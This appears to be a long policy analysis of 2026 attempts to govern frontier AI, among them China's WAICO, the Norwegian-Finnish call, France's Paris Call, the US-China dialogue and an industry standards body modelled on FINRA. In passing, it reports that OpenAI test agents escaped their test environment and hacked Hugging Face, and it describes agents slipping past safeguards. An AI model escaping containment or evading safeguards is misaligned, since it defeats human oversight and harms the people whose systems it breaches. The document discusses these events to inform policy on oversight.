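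WAICO may not legally exist yet. Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants and lawyers, reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November 2026. But it gave the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the agreement's entry into force with Russia's acceptance of it.

The rules on voting and funding will matter more in the long run. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the official news agency Xinhua, covers the organisation's aims and its Shanghai headquarters but doesn't mention voting or dues. If China pays most of the budget, other members will have little reason to leave and little power to object. If members share the cost, their payments will be an early sign of how much they value membership.

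WAICO shows how quickly a sponsor can found an organisation. China went from a proposal to 29 signatures in under a year, whereas the founders of GPAI took 18 months to assemble about half as many members. WAICO is still too new to show much about sustaining an organisation. It could easily survive for decades as one of Gray's zombies, because a small office in Shanghai would cost China very little.

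### The Norwegian and Finnish call

A very different attempt began at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026, when Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, issued a joint appeal that other leaders could sign. The text, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at first carried 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland had two signatories, its president and its prime minister.

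In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and software. About ten weeks later, the leaders cited such breaches as grounds for mandatory testing and a possible international institution, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

Støre also told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he was responding to the concerns of people in AI companies about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In the days before the appeal, several of the industry's best-known executives had called for a slower pace.

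#### What the leaders asked for

The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked United Nations members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities.

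The last request is only to "explore" something close to an AI safety standards body, and no signatory agreed to found or pay for one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement set no technical thresholds and created no compulsory tests. Signing did not require leaders to take any further action by mid-October.

That made it easy to attract signatures, and nine more countries soon signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the start. The original signatories included Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, which have their own AI developers, but not the countries that host the leading ones.

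Three of the original countries, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, had signed the WAICO agreement two months earlier, as a list from the Russian news agency RIA Novosti shows. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. These governments evidently saw no need to choose between the two efforts, and nobody has yet forced them to.

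#### Where the institution would belong

Stubb and Støre left the form of the institution open, but both compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Stubb said he would prefer it to be inside the United Nations, but did not want people to reject the idea for that reason alone. Støre hoped the G7 and G20, which he called more focused than the UN, would take it up. Both remarks come from a Politico report that DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* summarised in Romanian.

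Leaving the host institution undecided makes sense at this stage, because Trump distrusts the United Nations and has strongly opposed AI safety measures. But a body inside the UN would have nearly 200 members and share the UN's budget problems, while one attached to the G7 would leave out China. Delaying the choice also delays the hardest disagreements, which are over who pays and who can block a decision.

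The comparison with the IAEA also makes the proposal look slightly stronger than it is. Governments that accepted nuclear inspections could get help with civilian nuclear power, and both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of weapons. The Norwegian and Finnish text promises poorer countries access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but it promises this to "countries across all regions", so it isn't a reason to accept inspection.

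### Singapore's incident-reporting pilot

Støre and Stubb hosted a virtual meeting of leaders in October to discuss what to do next. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote in a social media post on 28 October that interested countries could start a pilot programme for sharing reports of AI incidents securely, and learn what works before trying a wider scheme, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

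Wong wants the reports to include near misses that caused no harm, as aviation reports do. An example would be an agent getting through two of three safeguards before an engineer notices. Other developers could then check whether their own third safeguard would have stopped the agent.

Sharing reports of near misses is a much better starting point for a body without a sponsor than a shared testing programme. It needs a secure database and a few staff. It could also be a club good, if only those who contribute reports may read them. Suppose five countries each have one serious near miss a year. A country that shares its report receives four in return, while one that stays out can learn only from its own.

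Members could still cheat by sharing their minor incidents and hiding the embarrassing ones. The other four would struggle to notice, because nobody knows how many near misses to expect from a country. Aviation has partly solved this by protecting people who report. In the United States, for instance, pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

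Companies, not governments, would have most of the information, and the largest developers are in countries that have not signed the call. Singapore's government can report what happens when its own agencies and banks use a model, but it would need cooperation from developers in San Francisco or Hangzhou to learn what happened during training. At the end of October the pilot was still a suggestion, so it is too early to know which countries would provide useful information.

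### The Paris Call

France approached AI companies directly. On 9 November 2026, after a remote meeting that President Macron convened, six countries and ten companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Libnanews, a Lebanese site that relied on the French presidency's announcement, reports seven companies, not ten, and also names Microsoft.

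The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go badly wrong. The tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct a system. A public directory would list results that are not sensitive. The signatories also promised to develop common technical standards and follow them.

This text is more specific than the Norwegian and Finnish one, and far fewer countries signed it. Of the six that did, all but France were among the 20 countries that signed in September. So a quarter of the original group signed the more detailed commitments about seven weeks later. The comparison is rough, because governments without developers may have seen no reason to sign and the text remains open to others. But Barrett's work on shallow treaties would predict a drop.

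Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not among the six. Both prime ministers offered the expertise of their national AI institutes. Japan's, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, which left room not to adopt a common standard.

Two of the most important developers in the world, both American, signed although their government did not, whereas in theories of cooperation, when a country stays outside an agreement, its polluters do too. A standards body could also sign up companies directly, and so cover most of the systems that matter without waiting for the US government.

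It would still depend on Washington's tolerance. In June 2026, the American government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's latest models, and Anthropic said it had to restrict foreigners' access to them, according to Financial Express. A similar order could prevent a French or Japanese institute from testing a model that its developer was willing to share.

The call has other gaps. Google and Meta did not sign, so the signatories will be testing under rules that some of their main competitors have not accepted. Libnanews points out that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The public directory might put some pressure on developers, since customers and journalists would see a blank entry. But a developer can decide that a bad result is too sensitive to publish, unless someone else makes that judgement.

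### What Washington has offered

The United States is still building coalitions on AI. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on trusted supply chains that covers critical minerals, computer chips and the data centres that run AI. Its members have something to trade with one another. One may mine the minerals and another may make the chips, and each wants to be sure the others will not cut it off in a crisis.

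Membership therefore offers a material incentive, and the United States is the sponsor. India signed in February 2026 as part of a wider technology and supply-chain partnership with Washington, Financial Express reports. It was not among the early signatories of WAICO or of the Norwegian and Finnish call. India's choices are consistent with the idea that supply chains attract governments more than safety does, but they do not prove it, because India has its own reasons for avoiding a Chinese-led organisation, including a disputed border.

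Pax Silica does little for AI safety directly. Its members do not have to test their models, and they share an interest in getting more computing power, not in restricting its use. In principle, a supply-chain club could sell chips only to developers that pass safety tests. That would give developers a strong incentive to meet the standards, but it would make the standards depend on American goodwill.

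The American talks with China deal more directly with AI safety. Senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September 2026 and promised further discussion of AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Their presidents met a few days later. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. The two sides planned another exchange by November.

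Together, these two governments have authority over nearly all developers of frontier models. They could also punish a defection more credibly than a large group could. An agreement between them on even a short list of tests could matter more than a call for control with thirty signatures.

The two governments have so far agreed to talk, but not on any standard. A channel for incidents is in each side's own interest and needs little trust, because it helps them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Testing would require each to let the other learn something about its best models, and the safety-capability paradox is at its worst between two rivals. The dialogue also has no secretariat to keep it going if the next trade dispute sours relations.

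### Costs and overlapping members

| **Attempt** | **Led by** | **Who pays** | **What members gain** | **Position in late 2026** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPAI** (2020) | Canada and France | The OECD and the governments that host its centres | Research, and a say in the topics | Part of the OECD's work since 2024 |
| **Institute network** (2024) | United States, then Britain | Each member, for its own institute | Shared testing methods | Continues under a new name |
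| **Pax Silica** (2025) | United States | Members, through their own investments | Safer supplies of chips and minerals | Signed by India in February |
| **WAICO** (2026) | China | China, for the training it has promised | Training, and closer ties with China | 38 signatories; first ratifications |
| **Norwegian and Finnish call** (2026) | Norway and Finland | No common budget | A say in a possible institution | About 30 countries; reporting pilot suggested |
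| **US–China dialogue** (2026) | United States and China | Each government | Warning of dangerous incidents | Talks, with no agreed standard |
| **Paris Call** (2026) | France | Signatories, for their own testing | Early warnings and some test results | Six countries and ten companies |

None of the seven attempts has produced a safety standard that developers must follow. The two with the most tangible benefits are both backed by a great power, and neither focuses mainly on frontier safety. The middle powers have focused on safety but have mostly produced documents, with the exception of the institutes' joint tests.

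Many governments belong to several of these groups. Kenya is in the institute network and signed both the WAICO agreement and the September call. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI and signed the WAICO agreement. Belonging to several groups takes little effort while they require little of their members. It could become difficult if WAICO adopted one method for testing a model and the institute network another, since a small regulator would struggle to run both. Until then, a country such as Kenya could help everyone by passing methods between groups whose leaders barely cooperate.

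The attempts also compete for the same few people. A small foreign ministry might have two officials who understand AI, and they cannot attend meetings in Paris, Shanghai and New York as well as drafting sessions at ISO. GPAI's absorption into the OECD suggests that governments eventually recognize this problem.

### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November that he would put AI high on the group's agenda, according to Libnanews. His government wants to advance international standards and promote the use of AI against problems such as cancer and dementia. Støre had already said the British presidency would be a good place to pursue his proposal.

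The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan, but it has no permanent staff and changes its chair every year. It also works by consensus, so any member could strike a sentence about mandatory testing from the leaders' statement, and the United States probably would.

One encouraging precedent also comes from a London summit. In April 2009, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which still exists, to coordinate the rules that protect the world's banks and markets. They enlarged an existing forum and kept its small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, so they didn't have to draft a treaty or find much money.

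The leaders of 2009 all wanted to be seen to respond to a financial crisis that had just damaged their economies. The Hugging Face breach has not had that effect on Washington. But Britain already coordinates the institute network, to which the United States still belongs, and could follow the same method on a smaller scale by asking the G20 to recognise it and offering the network a few permanent staff. Either China would have to endorse a network that has not admitted it, or the members would have to let China in. Britain has about a year to find out which is possible before the G20 presidency passes to South Korea, where governments first agreed to set up the network.

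## Attempts led by AI companies

While governments debated where to house an AI institution, the largest developers began planning their own. On 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies met with G7 leaders at the group's summit in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

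The developers had a commercial reason to want a standards body, because a company may prefer a fixed test, even an expensive one, to an improvised order that can cost it weeks of sales. That month's American export controls froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted.

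### Hassabis's proposal

In an essay published on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body that would first choose benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily give the body any such model up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception or tried to get round its safeguards. It would update its tests about every three months at first. Later it would write secret tests of its own, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

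Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent experts to hold most of the board seats and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

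Hassabis treated the voluntary stage of this plan as a trial period. In its final form, the plan belongs in the "sponsor with incentives" cell, because the American government would close a huge market to any developer that failed.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that other technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea, and that Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

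The Trump administration considered a version of Hassabis's plan under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Li Jia's account of The Information's reporting, the draft executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it in public. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

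Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been holding working-group meetings since July, according to the Hong Kong news report *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (etnet, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said the leading laboratories had to set up a standards body even if the government did not support it.

### What is known about the planned authority

OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working together on a standards body, but most of the detail comes from unnamed sources in The Information's report of 24 September. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

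| | **On the record** | **From unnamed sources** |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Hassabis hoped for the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |
| **Tasks** | Hassabis proposed testing models before release | Support outside testing, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and settle what earlier safety pledges require |
| **Money** | Hassabis proposed that the industry pay most of it | No reported budget |
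| **Leaders** | No announcement | Several candidates |
| **Members** | Hassabis would include any developer whose model reaches the benchmarks | Undecided, with Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round of testing |
| **Penalties** | Hassabis proposed closing the American market to models that fail | Undecided |

The candidates to lead SAFA include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. The working group also discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, and Li Jia adds that nobody had formally contacted some of the others. The list includes people from both parties, which suggests that the founders want SAFA to survive a change of government.

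The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. A small staff could be enough if it only accredited auditors, but to run its own tests it would have to compete with its members for engineers, and those members would have to fund the team most likely to delay their products. Some in the group wanted SAFA to supplement the tests run by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which they thought had too few resources.

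In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) cautioned that her outlet had not independently verified the plan. By early December 2026, no established news outlet had reported a launch.

### Why brokers obey FINRA

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by its members' fees. It writes rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

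FINRA's authority comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished.

A voluntary body has neither of these supports, and without the first, it is limited in the penalties it can impose. Suppose SAFA's approval brings a developer $30 million a year in extra sales and the tests cost $20 million a year, so membership is worth $10 million a year. If SAFA fines the developer $50 million for skipping tests, the developer would need five years of membership to earn the money back, so it might resign instead. A stockbroker that resigned would lose most of its business.

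Three founding members would also find it hard to punish one another, because expelling one would remove a large share of the world's frontier models from SAFA's tests and perhaps a third of its budget. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one that breaks the rules with little effect on its revenue.

Even with legal backing, FINRA has a reputation for leniency. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but SLCG, a consulting firm, found that it had labelled none in the first year. SLCG's analysis of public records suggested that at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises people involved in securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding fault.

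The second support, an independent public supervisor, might be hard to find for AI even if Congress wanted one. The head of the federal testing centre resigned in July after about three months. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A supervisor that answers to the president's staff could be strict with a company the president dislikes and lenient with others.

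### What could replace legal force

Hassabis expects prestige to help persuade companies to have their models tested. Having a model tested would show that its developer had reached the frontier, which he told Axios was a "prestige kind of asset". This might attract a company that wants to be taken seriously, such as a newcomer raising money. It would matter less to Google or OpenAI, which are already known to be at the frontier. A company could also gain the prestige by being tested and then ignore the results.

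The threat of government action is probably a stronger motive. All three founders saw the government freeze Anthropic's models in June, and a credible industry test might persuade officials not to do it again. But this motive lasts only while the threat is believable, and if the White House loses interest in AI safety for three years, the founders lose one of their main reasons to keep funding the body.

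Existing consumer law could also give voluntary promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so a developer that advertised SAFA's tests but never ran them properly would be taking a legal risk. The FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. But the legal risk also encourages companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

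The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a discouraging precedent. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it when it had no real penalties, and reported in 2000 that its members were not improving their environmental record any faster than other chemical firms. ISO 14001 requires outside audits for certification, and its American members did comply better with regulations. The auditors may therefore matter more to SAFA than the standards, provided that a developer can't dismiss an auditor who finds a problem and hire a more lenient one.

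### Three other arrangements

SAFA's founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members exchange research and information about risks, and it publishes advice on good practice. The forum has lasted three years without a dominant sponsor, so fierce rivals can evidently sustain a body that requires little of them. That SAFA's founders are planning a second body suggests they do not expect the forum to take on more demanding work.

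According to Li Jia, a former participant in the forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

The Open Secure AI Alliance grew much faster. It started with about two dozen members on 27 July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By 4 August it had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include Nvidia, Visa and the bank Capital One. Several have contributed security software that others can use, such as a Microsoft toolkit for finding weaknesses in AI systems.

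The alliance has proposed an incident-reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Organisations would report attacks, misbehaving AI agents and near misses through a confidential channel. The alliance would analyse each report, warn anyone affected and point out safeguards that keep failing among its members. Banks and payment companies have reason to take part because they are likely targets and a warning could save them money.

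OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance by early August, so it may learn very little about what happens inside the companies whose models carry out an attack, even if it learns a lot about what happens to the victims. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the forum and could help them share information, but it would need the other developers' permission to pass on what they tell it in confidence.

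On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which news reports call either xAI or SpaceXAI. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026).

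Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check both the monitoring and the team, and have independent directors review the auditor's reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) stresses that all of this is voluntary. Zuckerberg could sign without changing his position, because the text makes every company responsible for the safety of its own technology.

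After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories had agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit because each company sets its own internal standards.

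| | **Members** | **What they have to do** | **Penalty for not doing it** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FINRA** | Nearly all American brokerage firms, by law | Follow detailed rules and accept inspections | Fines, suspension or the loss of most of their business |
| **Frontier Model Forum** (2023) | Six large developers | Exchange research and information | None |
| **Open Secure AI Alliance** (2026) | More than 120 firms, few of them frontier developers | Nothing compulsory; SAFE would invite reports | None |
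| **White House accord** (2026) | Five developers and Nvidia | Monitor models, hire an auditor and report to independent directors | None |
| **SAFA** (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Undecided | Undecided |

None of the company-led arrangements has its own penalties. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He added that new generations of models now come only weeks apart, which also makes an annual audit look slow.

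### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and that the argument is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere later backed France's Paris Call, which asks for independent testing, so Gomez seems to object more to who would write the rules than to testing itself.

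His worry is reasonable because a test costs a small company as much as a large one. If testing a model costs $5 million, a developer with sales of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent of its sales on the test, while one with sales of $100 million spends 5 per cent. Large companies could therefore raise the cost of safety tests and still benefit, if enough smaller rivals dropped out.

Hassabis's answer is to exempt every model below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. But they would lose the exemption once they caught up, and the founders would help choose the benchmarks used to judge when that happens. The board he described, with a majority of independent members, is a better safeguard. It would work best if the independent members chose their own successors and the founders committed their money several years ahead. Otherwise, the founders could withdraw funding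 from a board whose decisions they disliked.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have a further problem, because a body run by their closed-model competitors would have the most influence over open releases. Hassabis wants the same rules for open and closed models, and wants the body's developers to fix dangerous flaws found after release. The developer of a closed model can do that by changing the version on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it, so testing before release matters more for open models.

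Leaving open models out would avoid that conflict but weaken the body. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months, open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. SAFA's first round of tests will probably leave out many of the developers he had in mind.

Some officials share Gomez's suspicion. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" around their business. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the administration's AI policy.

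### Competition law

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Much of the evidence is public, including an essay Amodei published on 12 September calling for a slower pace, which the other companies' leaders endorsed the same day.

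The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but call a private agreement a "shortcut", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Their complaint is about the slowdown rather than SAFA, but SAFA might face a similar case.

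American courts are generally harder on rivals that agree to limit what they sell than on rivals that write a technical standard together. They usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, so a shared test of AI models' hacking ability would carry fairly little legal risk. The slowdown that Hassabis wanted his standards body to coordinate would carry the most, even though it might matter most in an emergency.

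Writing a standard does not fully protect companies from competition law either. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire-safety code, and argued on safety grounds, as SAFA would. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable under competition law.

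In 2004, Congress reduced the antitrust damages that a standards body can owe if it has registered its activities with the government and uses open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. This protection does not extend to the body's member companies. Giving Cohere, open-model developers and outside experts a real vote would address the charge that SAFA is a cartel, and would also reduce its legal risk by strengthening its claim to the protection.

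Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from competition law for safety discussions, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. The White House accord may help, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If that agreement works as the waiver Amodei wanted, it could be the most important part of the accord, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. But a president cannot change competition law by publishing commitments. He can discourage his officials from suing, but customers could still sue.

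### How much to leave to private bodies

The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the best general argument for SAFA's approach in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They argue that private standards are a "second-best" way to govern AI and that no ideal way exists. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, but these aims conflict, since public consultation takes time and experts often work for the companies concerned. Critics should therefore compare private standards with governments as they are.

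Governments have made serious mistakes with technical standards. In the 1990s, the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, which was designed to encrypt telephone calls while giving the police a way to listen in. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people used it, and the government dropped it within a few years. Mueller and Yoo argue that a flawed private standard does less damage because nobody has to adopt it.

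They also value competition between standards bodies. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew frustrated in the 1990s with slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and left with others to found the World Wide Web Consortium. The threat of such departures keeps a body responsive to its members.

That argument is weaker for safety standards. Berners-Lee wanted web pages that worked, and so did the people who used his standards. A developer unhappy with SAFA might want an easier test and could leave for a body that offers one, while outsiders bear the risk. Mueller and Yoo list such races to the bottom among the main problems with private standards, along with industry domination and barriers to participation. They think careful design and government support can manage these problems. But they are arguing for open bodies with many kinds of members, which gives less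 support to a body that three companies design in private.

In a commentary published before the plan for SAFA became known, Brookings took a more demanding view of the same proposal. It urged the G7 to accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. Its models are the money-laundering task force and the Basel Committee, whose rules governments and markets enforce.

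A company could reply that more participants would slow the body down, and the three years ISO takes to draft a standard support that. Brookings also wants the standards to cover fair access to computing power and other competition issues, which would give the founders more to disagree about. Governments could limit the delay by overseeing the process and letting the experts write the tests.

The condition on enforcement is harder to meet. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, has made a similar but milder point. Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory and independent audits in the meantime. Hassabis's original proposal did include a later legal requirement to pass the tests, but SAFA no longer has the support of the government that was supposed to impose it.

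A voluntary SAFA could still be useful if it spends its first years developing tests that a government later adopts. The accord allows that its commitments might one day become law. But a regulator could take over the founders' methods only if the founders publish enough about them.

### From an American body to an international one

Hassabis hoped that an American body would lead other countries towards shared standards. Axios found that he, Amodei and Altman all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Kahn compares this with drug regulation, where many countries' regulators rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. If foreign developers had to pass SAFA's tests to sell in the United States, other governments might accept the results instead of repeating the tests.

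That route requires the American law that SAFA does not have. It would also not cover models that governments build for their own armies, since those need not be sold in the United States.

China is unlikely to accept standards written by three American companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the state newspaper China Daily attacked Amodei's plan for a slowdown, writing that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The criticism would apply at least as well to SAFA. Amodei's essay openly aimed, among other things, to widen the American lead, which gave Chinese officials little reason to treat safety as its only purpose.

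Trade law raises a more technical obstacle. The WTO treaty on technical barriers to trade gives special weight to standards from an international body, which must be open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. In 2012, the WTO's appeal judges decided that a group of countries that had agreed on rules for catching tuna without killing dolphins did not qualify, because other countries could join only by invitation. A SAFA that chose its own members would probably fail the same test, leaving governments that adopted its standards with no extra protection in a trade dispute.

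SAFA could avoid some of this by writing the tests and letting others turn them into international standards. It could submit a finished method to ISO, where China and about 50 other countries could comment on it and vote. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised in the Paris Call to help develop common technical standards, which gives them a reason to share SAFA's work with the national AI institutes. But the founders would have to give up control over the final wording, and they may value that control more than a wider audience.

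## Proposed designs and what each gives its members

A standards body can easily offer members a say over the wording of a standard, but few governments or companies would accept costly tests in return for that alone. Designers of AI bodies have therefore looked for stronger reasons to join and stay. Some proposals would restrict trade with non-members. Others would share technology or information with members, or rely mainly on the rules of the agreement.

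### Restricting trade with outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that match the IAIO's standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the regulator would license the training of very large models, the companies that train them and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

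IAIO members would refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. The IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone. The design borrows from ICAO, whose audits matter because large countries act on them. Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, although better aircraft must explain much of the improvement.

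The leading AI countries would first have to regulate their own developers and help other governments set up similar regulators. A group of them would then found the IAIO and pass the import rules. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect such regulation, but in late 2026 the American government was still relying on a voluntary accord with its largest AI companies.

A trade ban also costs the country that imposes it, so each member might wait for the others to act. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Members would then enforce the ban by default, and a government that wanted to exempt a friendly outsider would have to get the international rules changed.

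This makes the body harder to found, because governments have to commit to more at the start. It could also make a departure more damaging. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, the remaining members might fall back on weaker rules or abandon the agreement.

#### If the United States or China stays out

The IAIO would probably not work without the United States. If it stayed out, members would have to ban products that depend on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because American companies make many of the models that businesses elsewhere use. In Nordhaus's climate club, a small tariff slightly enriched the members that charged it, but a ban on American AI would take useful tools away from members' own companies. The US government could see this and might not believe that members would impose the ban.

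China's absence would do less damage if the United States were a member, because Chinese exporters would risk losing the American, European and Japanese markets together. But the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had already restricted sales of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China by 2023, as Ho and colleagues note, so members would have less left to threaten China with. Chinese developers also give away capable open models, which firms can download without passing through customs.

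Because the IAIO would certify countries rather than companies, a company could pass every test and still lose access to members' markets if its country had no certificate. Companies sometimes sign agreements that their governments don't, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the Paris Call.

Trager and colleagues would let a government ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, which would cost less than building a full domestic regulator. Offering the same service to willing companies from uncertified countries would solve much of the problem, although their governments could still forbid them to hand over a model.

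The ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can check where a chip came from, but can't tell by looking at a car's brakes which AI model helped design them. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products, and expect export controls would have to develop further.

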